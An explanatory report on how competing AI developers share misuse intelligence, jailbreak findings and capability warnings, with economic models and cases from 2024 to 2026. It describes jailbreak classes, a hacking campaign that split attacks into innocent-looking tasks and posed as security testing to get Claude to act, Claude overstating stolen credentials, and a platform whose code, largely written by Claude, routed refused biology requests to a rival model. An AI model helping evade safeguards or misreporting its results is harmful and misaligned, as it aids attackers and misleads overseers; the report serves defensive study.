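# How Rival AI Developers Share Misuse Intelligence and Vulnerability Findings

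## What AI companies can tell each other about misuse and flaws, and why rivals might

Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable of their time, compete for the same customers, staff and investors. They also face many of the same abusers. Hackers, fraudsters and state propagandists open accounts to use commercial chatbots as other customers do, and some hold accounts with several companies. Since 2024, developers have shared with each other some of what they learn about these people, the tricks that defeat the companies' protections and the dangerous abilities found in model tests.

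Suppose a hacker asks one company's chatbot to help write phishing messages, emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. The company notices, closes the account and keeps a record of the email address and internet connections behind it. That evening the hacker signs up with a rival, whose staff see only a new customer. A warning would take the first company minutes to write and might save the rival weeks of investigation. But the first company would be helping a competitor and taking on any risk that came with sending the warning.

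According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that an actor it had earlier disrupted was the same one Anthropic had described in a threat report. The account doesn't show that a ban at one company drove the actor to the other. Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that when actors spread their work over several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they use any one of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports finding such actors increasingly often.

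### What there is to share

A threat actor is a person or group, sometimes working for a state, that tries to use or attack a system for harmful ends. Misuse intelligence is information about who is abusing AI models, why and how. The easiest form to share is the indicator, a technical trace that another company can search for, such as an internet address, a domain or a pattern of accounts. In one case, OpenAI found that the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. A rival's security team or an email provider could search for that address among its own users within the hour.

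Indicators such as network addresses go out of date quickly. A Russian-language operator whom OpenAI banned ran several accounts through proxies (relay computers that hide a user's location) and short-lived hosting, so any single address would soon have become useless. A description of an operator's habits stays useful for longer, but it also reveals more. An actor who learns which habit exposed him will drop it, and a careful reader can work out what the company monitors and what it misses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that governments hold back some intelligence because it could reveal their sources or methods. Companies have the same worry, and they also worry about privacy, because an indicator may identify a customer who turns out to be innocent.

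Companies can also share information about flaws in their safeguards, which are the measures that keep a model from giving harmful help, such as training, filters and account bans. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks are similar, and a family of them that exploits the same weakness is called a jailbreak class. That weakness is often present in several companies' models. Few recipients can use this information, because only the people who control a model can retrain it or change its filters. They need a jailbreak's exact text to check whether it works on their own model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* accordingly lists jailbreak "artifacts" among the things its members may exchange. The Forum (FMF) is the industry non-profit through which the largest US developers agreed in March 2025 to share such information.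 If the text gets out, attackers have a working method, and competitors can tell the sender's customers about the flaw.

The third kind is the capability of concern, the Frontier Model Forum's term for a model ability that could cause large-scale harm. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives as examples help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive hacking, and autonomous action by a model. A rival whose next model will soon reach the same level could test for the ability before release. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) argues that outside evaluators can prepare their tests if they know when training will end, and that governments can prepare their cybersecurity and police responses. But the sender reveals how far its research has got and perhaps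 when it will launch, and may also tell malicious people what has become possible. In the White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023, *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to publish their tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as they could do so responsibly.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) distinguishes all such information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and it runs in several directions. An incident report goes one way, to a government authority, after an event that meets a set definition.

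### How computer security handles the same problem

Over decades, computer security has developed a standard practice of advance notice. Whoever finds a flaw tells the affected company before making it public, and usually sets a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in Google's own software and other companies', normally allows 90 days. The delay protects users while engineers write the fix, and the deadline keeps the company from putting it off. When several products contain the same flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all the makers and try to get them to agree on one disclosure date.

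Firms in the same sector warn each other about attackers through information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs. A presidential directive of May 1998 encouraged the owners of critical US infrastructure to set these up. Members were to tell each other about breaches and how to prevent them, and to receive threat information from government agencies. In January 2001, nineteen technology companies, including competitors, announced their own ISAC.

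Senders also label messages to show how far recipients may share them. Under the widely used Traffic Light Protocol, recipients must keep a red message to themselves, may share an amber one within their organisation and with clients who need it, and may share a green one with the wider security community but not the public. They may share a clear message with anyone. The labels are not legally binding, but they work because a firm that ignores them can expect to receive less information in future.

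These arrangements don't suit AI models well. A software flaw sits in a particular product or component, and the companies that ship it can usually be listed. AI developers train their models on similar text with similar methods, so a jailbreak that works on one model may work on many, even though the models share no such component. Whoever finds the jailbreak may not know which developers to warn. Some of the affected models may also be open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and no company can recall those copies.

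A repair is also harder to define for an AI model than for ordinary software, where a programmer can often correct the faulty lines and show that the attack now fails. A developer can train a model to refuse known examples and add a filter, yet a rephrased version may still get through. The companies that made the White House commitments acknowledged that weaknesses may survive even thorough red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its faults. A 90-day deadline makes less sense if nobody can say what would count as a fix.

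Warnings about jailbreaks can also be risky to share. A software company can tell the public to install an update without explaining how the attack works. But many jailbreaks are ordinary sentences, so a clear description is close to a usable copy, and the proof that one works may be an answer no one should circulate, such as instructions for a weapon. A vague warning is safer to send, but the recipient can do little with it.

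### Why a competitor would share at all

Economists took up the question when the US government began to promote ISACs. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled two firms that each spend money to make a breach less likely. When a firm shares information, part of its spending also protects its partner. In the simplest case, each unit of shared protection replaces one unit of the partner's own. If each firm would spend 10 on its own and shares half of its security knowledge, each needs to spend only 6.67 to stay as safe as before, because the other's spending supplies a further 3.33 of protection.

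The arrangement breaks down once each firm decides for itself how much to share. A firm that receives good information cuts its own security budget, and so has less to send back. Gordon and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium, an outcome no firm can improve on by changing its own choice alone, is one where nobody shares anything. They get this result even without counting the most obvious motive for silence, the business a firm may win when a breach hurts its competitor. The little evidence they had was consistent with this result. In a 2002 survey of companies, fewer than 10% of respondents said they notified an ISAC after a security incident, and about 48% said they notified no one.

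In their model, receiving help can also make a firm slightly more likely to be breached. In one numerical example, the firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. It still comes out ahead because it saves more than it expects to lose. That reasoning is sound for a firm that bears its own losses. But when a chatbot helps a fraudster, most of the loss falls on the fraudster's victims, so a developer that shrank its own investigations team because it could rely on rivals' warnings would be saving money at the victims' expense.

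Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, are more hopeful because their model includes customers. Two firms with competing products choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices. A firm that shares can lose sales if news of its breaches leaks. But sharing also reassures the rival's buyers, so the rival can charge more, which eases the pressure on the first firm's prices. Firms therefore gain more from sharing when customers can switch products more easily, and large firms gain more than small ones. Frontier developers are few and large, and their products are similar, so they look like good candidates for sharing. I would be cautious about relying on this result, because it requires buyers to notice and reward the cooperation, and part of the gain comes from weakening the price competition that antitrust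 law exists to protect. Even under these favourable assumptions, the firms never share all their security information.

A simple example with invented numbers shows the conflict. Developers A and B each come across one useful warning a month. Sending it to the other leaves the sender 1 point worse off and the rival 3 points better off.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
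| **A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If A and B meet only once, A does better by withholding, whatever B does. A gets 3 instead of 2 if B shares, and 0 instead of −1 if B withholds. The same holds for B, so both withhold and get 0, when each would have got 2 if both had shared. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) use in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* to describe security agreements among any number of firms.

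Suppose the exchange recurs every month and a single refusal ends it permanently. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm places on next month's payoff compared with this month's. Sharing every month is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). Withholding is worth 3 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3. More generally, the threshold equals what a firm loses by sending information divided by what it gains from the information it receives.

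A company that expects to face the same rivals next year should easily exceed the 1/3 threshold for patience, but one that expects to leave them far behind within months might not. Patience makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a firm that expects its rival to stay silent still does best by staying silent too.

The cost of 1 was a low estimate. The Frontier Model Forum says that fear of regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability reduces sharing. The FMF speaks for the companies and argues for legal protections, so it has an interest in stressing these fears, but two cases from the early 2000s, described by Gal-Or and Ghose, suggest they have some basis. In one, the security firm NGSS broke with CERT after claiming that CERT had passed its findings to third parties, including potential competitors. In the other, a hacker intercepted CERT documents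 about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. If the risk of a leak, a lawsuit or a lost contract raises the cost of sending from 1 to 2, the threshold rises to 2/3, and at a cost of 3 no amount of patience is enough.

The same calculation applies to unequal partners. A developer with a large investigations team may send warnings worth 3 and get back warnings worth 1.5. Its threshold is 2/3 even at the original cost, while its partner's is still 1/3.

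So far the example has assumed that each firm can see whether the other has shared. In practice, a rival that reports nothing may have found nothing, or may be withholding what it found. If withholding is discovered only half the time, and sharing stops when it is, the threshold in the example rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If it is discovered one time in five, the threshold rises to about 0.71. Mistaken suspicion can also end sharing. If each of two honest firms has a 5% chance every month of looking like a cheat, and one suspicion ends the arrangement, it has about a 36% chance of lasting ten months.

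Naghizadeh and Liu show that sufficiently patient firms can still sustain nearly full sharing under such conditions, with milder penalties than a permanent break. One way is for an outside monitor to publish its judgement, which may be mistaken, of how fully each firm has shared. Another is for firms to report their suspicions of each other on a common platform. The platform needs at least three firms, because a third has to identify which of two suspects held back. Both methods sometimes penalise honest firms. The proof also requires outsiders to detect concealment more often than not, which is a lot to assume for jailbreaks or unreleased capabilities.

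This suggests that companies are likely to share some of the three kinds of information more readily than others. An indicator takes little effort to send, and few companies want hackers as customers. Sharing a jailbreak embarrasses the sender, and the jailbreak can spread. Reporting a dangerous capability reveals research progress, and the sender may be the only company that knows the capability exists.

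### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Developers had by then publicly promised, in the White House commitments of July 2023, to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. These subjects cover all three kinds of information. The signatories also committed to set up or join a forum for common standards, where they could share news of threats as well. This commitment is firmer than "work toward", and outsiders can check whether a company belongs to such a forum.

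In May 2024 sixteen organisations signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government announced with South Korea. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and more had joined by February 2025. These commitments covered companies from more parts of the world than the American ones but were less demanding. In the copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, the only commitment on this point is "to work toward information sharing", which appears in a list of current best practices and doesn't specify what to share or with whom. A later paragraph commits companies to giving "trusted actors" the details that they cannot publish. It lists home governments as an example and does not mention competitors. Both sets of commitments are voluntary, and neither includes a deadline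 for warning anyone.

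## The OpenAI and Microsoft report on state-linked hackers, February 2024

On 14 February 2024, seven months after the White House commitments, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly announced that hackers linked to four governments had been using their AI models, and that OpenAI had closed the accounts it found. Bob Rotsted, who led OpenAI's intelligence work on hackers, said the announcement was one of the first times an AI company had publicly discussed such use (Reuters, carried by Insurance Journal, 2024).

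Each company published its own account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) gives each group a single sentence. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) has longer profiles and adds rules for future cases. Both use Microsoft's names for the groups, in which the second word indicates the country. Other security firms use different names. Forest Blizzard, for instance, overlaps with the group they call Fancy Bear, and Emerald Sleet with Kimsuky.

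| Group | Linked to | What it used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Researching companies and security tools, fixing and writing scripts, drafting likely phishing content |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers, looking up intelligence agencies, fixing code, learning how to hide processes on a computer |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran (Revolutionary Guard) | App and web programming, drafting phishing emails, learning how malware avoids detection |
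| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding defence experts, studying known software flaws, basic scripts, drafting likely phishing content |
| Forest Blizzard | Russia (military intelligence) | Researching satellite communications and radar, basic scripts |

Much of this is ordinary office work done for a bad purpose. Emerald Sleet had been posing as universities and charities to get experts on North Korea to share their views, and it used the models to find such experts and draft messages likely meant for them. Crimson Sandstorm used the models to write a fake email from a development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the hackers had built.

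OpenAI's account makes its customers' behaviour look a little milder than Microsoft's does, though this may be only because its summaries are so short. OpenAI writes that Crimson Sandstorm researched common ways for malware to evade detection. Microsoft adds that the group tried to get help writing code for that purpose and asked how to disable antivirus software. Microsoft also reports that Charcoal Typhoon sought advanced commands of the kind a hacker needs once inside a network, which OpenAI doesn't mention. Microsoft describes one refusal, when Salmon Typhoon asked for help with possibly malicious code. Neither company says how often the models refused.

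### How Microsoft's tracking could lead to OpenAI's accounts

Microsoft says in a single sentence that it collected the activity from "known threat actor infrastructure" and shared it with OpenAI so that OpenAI could look for abuse of its platform. The two posts describe some of the other steps, and readers have to infer the rest.

1. Microsoft was already following the groups. Microsoft says it tracked more than 300 threat actors at the time, 160 of them state hacking groups, and constantly compared the online identities and infrastructure they used.
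2. It saw activity on infrastructure it had already tied to the five groups. It doesn't say what this infrastructure was or how it could observe it. Presumably it included servers, domains or email accounts, and some of the traffic pointed to an AI service.
3. It passed its findings to OpenAI.
4. OpenAI looked for matching accounts. The likeliest method, though neither company confirms it, is a search for accounts that had signed up with the same email addresses or connected from the same internet addresses. OpenAI does say that its investigators study how suspects use the platform and what they seem to be trying to achieve.
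5. OpenAI closed the accounts it had identified.

Each company had information the other lacked. OpenAI had the accounts and their conversations, but a spy's request to fix a script looks much the same as a student's. Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice president for customer security, told Reuters that the hackers were using the technology "like any other user". Microsoft knew which infrastructure belonged to which group, and that information could make an otherwise unremarkable account suspicious.

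OpenAI probably gave Microsoft some information as well. Microsoft's profiles describe specific requests from the hackers, including one from Emerald Sleet to explain a particular flaw in a Microsoft support tool. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI told Microsoft what it had found in the accounts, but Microsoft ran its own AI services and may have seen some of the requests there. Bajak (2024) reports Microsoft as saying that all the cases involved models belonging to the two partners, which is consistent with both explanations.

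A search that starts from known infrastructure would probably miss a group that opened a ChatGPT account with a new email address, over a connection it had never used in an attack. The five groups may therefore be the ones that took the least care. The method can also produce false matches, because an innocent customer may share a relay server with a hacker. Neither company describes the checks OpenAI made before it closed an account.

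### What the companies published and what they left out

A reader can learn a good deal from the posts about how the hackers behaved and very little about how the companies knew.

| | In the two posts |
|---|---|
| Number of accounts | None given |
| Prompts | Paraphrases only |
| Indicators | None for the AI accounts |
| Dates | Salmon Typhoon's use "throughout 2023"; no dates for the discovery, the warning or the bans |
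| Evidence for attribution | The name of the state or agency, with no evidence tying the accounts to the group |

The companies deliberately withheld the number of accounts involved. Reuters asked Burt and Rotsted how much activity they had seen and how many accounts they had suspended, and neither would say. The five groups might have used five accounts or several hundred. Microsoft also calls its profiles a sample, so it may have found other groups that it didn't describe.

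Other AI developers could do little with the posts, which contain no address or domain to search for. A security team at Google or Anthropic, for example, could not have used them to check whether Salmon Typhoon also had an account with their company. OpenAI or Microsoft may have sent such details privately, but neither post mentions it.

Microsoft offered the wider security community a list of nine techniques, with names such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). It was working with MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains widely used catalogues of attack methods, to add the techniques to those catalogues so that investigators at different companies would have the same words for the same behaviour. However, the list is a poor record of what the five groups did. Only five of the nine techniques appear in the profiles. The other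 four, which include using a model to get around two-factor authentication, may be techniques Microsoft had seen elsewhere or only expected, since it says the list also draws on "other potential misuse of AI". Two techniques in the profiles are missing from the list.

Outsiders can check that these groups exist and carried out earlier attacks, because security firms had tracked them for years under other names. But they have to rely on Microsoft for the link between a group and a particular AI account. OpenAI's agreement adds little evidence, because its search began with Microsoft's leads. A spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington rejected the claims as "groundless smears", while Russian, Iranian and North Korean diplomats did not immediately respond to Reuters, Insurance Journal reported.

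The clearest result was the closure of the hackers' accounts. Neither company said in its post whether the hackers came back under other names or moved to another company's model. OpenAI also began to report on misuse regularly. By October 2025, it counted more than 40 networks that it had disrupted and publicly described since February 2024, including the later cases of actors using several companies' models.

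### How much the models helped

Both companies played down the danger. OpenAI concluded that the hackers' activity was consistent with its earlier tests with outside experts, in which GPT-4, its best model at the time, gave only "limited, incremental" help beyond that of public non-AI tools. Microsoft reported no significant attacks using the models it monitored, and no especially new methods.

This finding covered only the models of 2023 and the hackers the companies had caught. It was convenient for OpenAI and Microsoft, which were selling those models, but the activity they described supports it. For example, Salmon Typhoon's questions about intelligence agencies and public figures resembled ordinary web searches.

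Burt gave Reuters a different reason for the ban. Microsoft didn't want hackers it had identified to have the technology, whether or not they had broken a law or its terms of service, because the technology was "both new and incredibly powerful". The ban did not cover Microsoft's search engine, Bing, so a banned group could still use it to look up much of the same material. The two positions are compatible if the ban was a precaution against what later models might do. Edward Amoroso, a former security chief at AT&T, told Bajak that such models might not look like an immediate threat but would eventually be among the most powerful weapons of every state's hackers.

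The companies' assessments have since shifted somewhat. In October 2025, OpenAI still maintained that hackers used AI to work faster and gained no new offensive ability from its models. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft*, published in March 2026, called AI a "force multiplier" throughout an attack and reported early experiments with AI agents, but no large-scale use of them.

### Whether Microsoft and OpenAI were rivals

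If OpenAI and Microsoft were really partners, we can learn little from the case about whether competitors will help each other. In February 2024, Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor, with a reported $13 billion, and had received a non-voting seat on its board after the upheaval of November 2023, according to NBC Philadelphia. It also supplied all of OpenAI's cloud computing and built OpenAI's models into its own products.

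But the two companies also sold to the same customers. Businesses could buy access to OpenAI's models from OpenAI or through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and Microsoft's Copilot was an alternative to ChatGPT. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2024), its annual report to US regulators, names OpenAI as a competitor in AI products and in search and news advertising. Microsoft first listed OpenAI as a competitor in this filing, five months after the joint disclosure. Much of the overlap predated the listing, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the two companies had always expected to compete.

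Microsoft had a reason to help OpenAI that an ordinary competitor would lack, because it was an investor. In the invented example of developers A and B, the sender of a warning loses 1 point and the recipient gains 3, so a company that gets nothing back does better to stay silent. If an investor recovers a share *s* of the recipient's gain, its net gain from sending the warning is 3*s* − 1, which is positive when *s* is above one third. It then benefits from sharing even in a single exchange, without any return favour. Microsoft's actual share would be hard to estimate, since it could benefit through its investment, its cloud business and its own sales of OpenAI's models.

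Microsoft says that it and OpenAI can respond when threat actors surface because their partnership "extends to security", and that the work protected "our mutual customers". The case shows that combining one company's knowledge of hackers with another's account records can work, but it is weak evidence that Microsoft would do the same for Google.

### Microsoft's promise to warn other AI companies

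Microsoft's post sets out four principles for dealing with the state hackers, manipulation campaigns and criminal gangs it tracks. Microsoft will act against them when they use its own AI services, regularly exchange information with others about how these groups use AI, and tell the public what it has found and done, as appropriate. It also promises that when it detects a threat actor using another provider's AI, it "will promptly notify the service provider and share relevant data". The provider can then check the finding for itself and decide what to do under its own policies.

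This is much firmer than the White House promise to "work toward" sharing. It specifies what triggers a warning and who receives it, makes no exception for competitors and requires nothing in return. OpenAI promised less on the same day. It said it regularly exchanges information about state-linked actors with industry partners and others, but did not commit to warning a particular company whose model a hacker was using.

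Microsoft's wording still gives it wide discretion. "Promptly" could mean an hour or a month, and Microsoft alone decides which data are relevant. It promises to inform the public of what it does under the principles only "as appropriate", so outsiders might not know whether it has kept its promise to warn others.

A later case also involved OpenAI. In *Open SesameOp* (2026), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Microsoft researcher Anna Seitz explains how the company's incident response team found a backdoor, malware that gives an intruder lasting access to a computer. The intruder sent commands to the infected machines through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, so the network traffic looked like ordinary use of an AI product.

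Microsoft gave its findings to OpenAI, which identified and disabled an API key, the credential a program uses to connect to the service, and the account behind it. Microsoft may well have found the key in the malware's code, since the malware would have needed one to connect, though Seitz doesn't say so. OpenAI was the obvious company to identify the key's owner. OpenAI's review found that the account had made only limited API calls and had not otherwise used the company's models.

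The principle worked as written in that case, but between the same two companies. In its March 2026 assessment, Microsoft says it has worked with "industry and platform providers" to limit misuse, but it names only one AI developer, OpenAI, as a collaborator. The assessment also describes North Korean IT workers using AI platforms to invent false identities and win remote jobs. It doesn't name most of those platforms, so a reader can't tell whether their owners received a warning. Microsoft may have privately notified Google, Anthropic or others, and its principles let it decide whether to announce such notices.

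## Threat reports on actors who use several companies' models, 2024 to 2026

On 30 May 2024, three and a half months after OpenAI and Microsoft announced the bans on five state-linked hacking groups, OpenAI published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). The report describes five campaigns that tried to sway public opinion while hiding who ran them. Two originated in Russia, one in China and one in Iran, and an Israeli company ran the fifth. OpenAI says it gave "detailed threat indicators" to industry peers, a step that neither company's February post had mentioned.

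Such reports soon became routine. OpenAI issued more in October 2024 and on 21 February 2025, when it called itself the first AI lab to publish such reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its own in March, August and November 2025. The August report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), covers a large extortion operation, North Korean job fraud and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware. The next in the series, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September 2026 and covers topics from hacking to weapons design and biology.

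OpenAI also continued its series, with a February 2026 report on romance scams, fake law firms and propaganda, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). It published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June. Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026) covered another disclosure in August. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reported that by October OpenAI had found a Russian operation that it placed in Category 5 of a six-step scale of reach, the highest rating it had given so far.

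Google and Microsoft have also published findings, and rivals have used them. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts used to invent job applicants, write their references and answer interview questions. It noted that the methods matched those Microsoft and Google had attributed to a scheme possibly run from North Korea. A public description of a group's methods can therefore help a competitor interpret what it sees, even if the description includes no address or account name to search for.

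### Public reports and private warnings

Attackers can read a public report as soon as the publisher's rivals can. Suppose a hacker has accounts with companies A and B, and A discovers him. If A warns B privately on Monday and publishes on Friday, B has four days to find his account and look for others connected to it. If A only publishes, he may abandon his account with B before B finds it. B can still search its records for the addresses in the report and learn that he had been a customer, but by then he may have a new account somewhere else.

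A private warning, however, helps only the companies that receive it. A public report can reach email providers, small AI developers and victims that the publisher would not have thought to contact, and outsiders can check it. A company can also do both. In May 2024, OpenAI published its findings and sent the detailed indicators to peers. From March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum also had a private channel for such details.

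A third route is to pass an indicator to the security industry without first publishing an account of the case. OpenAI's full February 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes accounts possibly linked to North Korea whose users asked ChatGPT to debug code. The code contained web addresses that hosted malicious programs unknown to security firms. OpenAI removed identifying details and submitted the addresses to an online scanning service. It says several firms' products now reliably detect the programs.

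### Two operations of Chinese origin, February 2025

The same report describes two operations that probably originated in China. OpenAI named the first "Peer Review". Its operators used ChatGPT to write what looked like sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool. According to the pitches, the tool collected posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, picked out calls to attend protests about human rights in China, and sent reports to the Chinese authorities. The operators also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify any of these claims.

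One of the operators also used ChatGPT to fix code that appeared to run the tool. The code most often listed Meta's Llama 3.1 as the model for the tool's analysis and writing, which is how OpenAI learned about the other US lab's model without Meta's help. The code shows only which models its author intended to use. OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool ran on OpenAI's models and says it doesn't know whether anyone used the code.

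A warning to Meta might not have achieved much. The code called Llama, an open-weight model, through Ollama, a program for running such models on one's own computer. This requires no Meta account, so Meta would have had no account to close and no conversations to read. The same operator mentioned Alibaba's Qwen and a DeepSeek model in code apparently meant for analysing malware. Both Chinese companies also release open-weight models.

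The second operation, "Sponsored Discontent", used ChatGPT to write short comments attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident, and long Spanish-language articles critical of the United States. Accounts posing as Indians and Americans posted the comments on X. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published the articles, often on the day ChatGPT wrote them, and at least one was labelled as sponsored. OpenAI had not previously seen a Chinese influence operation place long articles in mainstream Latin American media. It rated the campaign Category 4 because these outlets have many readers, though it could not measure how many people read the articles.

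The evidence that an operation used a second company's model comes only from Peer Review. The report's summary can be read to mean that both operations used the other US lab's model, but the detailed account of Sponsored Discontent mentions only ChatGPT.

OpenAI doesn't say that it warned Meta about Peer Review before publishing. It released no account details for either operation, but it printed the surveillance tool's name, the name of a Chinese company credited in some of the articles, and nineteen headlines. Another developer could search its own records for these. The report doesn't mention any company that had acted on information about either case.

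The same report describes two cases in which OpenAI and Meta did exchange warnings about other actors. After OpenAI shared what it knew about a romance scam, Meta investigated and said the activity seemed to come from a newly established scam compound in Cambodia. In the other case, OpenAI banned a group of accounts after a lead from Meta. Both groups of scammers looked for victims on Meta's social networks. Meta could see the messages they posted and OpenAI could see them writing the messages, so each company had information the other needed. The two companies compete in AI models, but these exchanges provide little evidence about whether either would warn the other of an actor who used both companies' models.

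### GTG-1002, the espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

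The hackers had built software that divided an attack into small technical jobs and gave each to a copy of Claude. On its own, a job such as scanning a server or testing a password might have looked like ordinary security work. The hackers also claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted through the data it found. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

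Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It bases this on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, but doesn't explain how it counted a unit of work. The report's two worked examples allow a rough check. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours extracting a database, and the person spends five to twenty minutes. Even if Claude took the shortest time and the person the longest, the person would account for about 14 percent of the total time in both examples. That is consistent with Anthropic's estimate, though a short time spent choosing targets may matter more than a longer time spent scanning.

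Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

Anthropic says it notified the authorities, "industry partners" and, where appropriate, the affected organisations. It doesn't name the partners, say whether they included rival AI developers, or say when it told them. It investigated and banned accounts over ten days, and published about two months after first detecting the activity. It names no other company that found the same hackers on its own systems. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, but it thought the case probably reflected how people were misusing other leading models too. OpenAI or Google could have checked whether this group was misusing their models in the same way if they had known what to look for.

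The report gave rival developers little help. Its text lists no internet addresses, domains, malicious files or account details, and gives no reason for omitting them. A rival could look for accounts that made several requests a second, used common hacking tools and claimed to be testing a client's security, but many professional security testers would also fit that description.

Because Anthropic left out the addresses of the computers the group worked from, outside security teams could neither search for the intruders nor check its attribution to China. Leaving out the group's programs is easier to defend, because the group relied mostly on widely available tools and a list of them would not have distinguished it from other users of the same software. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic printed network addresses for several other hacking groups and described the 2025 campaign as "suspected"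 state-sponsored, which is more cautious than the original wording.

### Actors who moved between models in 2026

By 2026, some users were sending each request to whichever model would accept it. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) describes one example, which OpenAI attributed to a person linked to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The user later asked it to polish status reports on the same campaign, which suggests the work had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI said the wider operation involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and used DeepSeek and Qwen as well as ChatGPT.

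Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the clearest case of an actor moving between rivals' models. In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that might help vaccine developers but might also make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' location and reached Claude through a service that kept no record of conversations.

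Its developers had noticed that researchers disliked being refused, so they added a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model. Later they made the switch more systematic. Their software had a test that submitted prompts Claude would normally reject, and the test failed if any reached Claude. Claude had written much of this code because the developers described the task as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

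At the end of its investigation in May, about four months before it published the case, Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI labs and government authorities what it had found. Without the warning, the competitor would probably have seen only isolated biology questions and not known about the grant application or the military institute where the work was to take place. The operator regained access to Claude within days. Anthropic does not name the competitor or describe any action it took.

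A China-based studio also used several companies' models at once. It built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with invented people whose messages Claude wrote. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas and at least 25,000 people who had talked to them. The studio also hired real people for video calls, and a different company's model suggested replies for them to send. A third model edited the profile pictures. Anthropic gave the relevant details directly to the other AI providers and says it worked with them to disrupt the operation.

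In this case, Anthropic published domains, a network address and the names of app files that it believed the studio controlled. It left the publisher accounts behind the apps out of the report and shared them directly with Apple and Google. It also told both companies how the apps had evaded store review, and included this in the report. One method was a part of the interface that switched on only during a review.

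The best evidence that one AI developer's warning led another to act comes from a small operation in Kenya. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who kept returning to OpenAI's platform after being banned. Anthropic investigated and found an account that used Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50. Many praised Kenya's energy minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices, and others claimed the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The user had told Claude to make the tweets sound like the spontaneous views of ordinary people. Anthropic removed the account and built a way to detect similar behaviour.

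Anthropic found no sign that the tweets had reached real people, so the benefit here was modest. Anthropic doesn't say what OpenAI's tip contained, how quickly it acted on the tip, or whether it sent anything back. It also doesn't say whether the user came to Claude because of OpenAI's bans or had used both services all along. But Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent a rival's contribution to its own investigation, so the credit it gave OpenAI is more persuasive than a general statement about working with partners.

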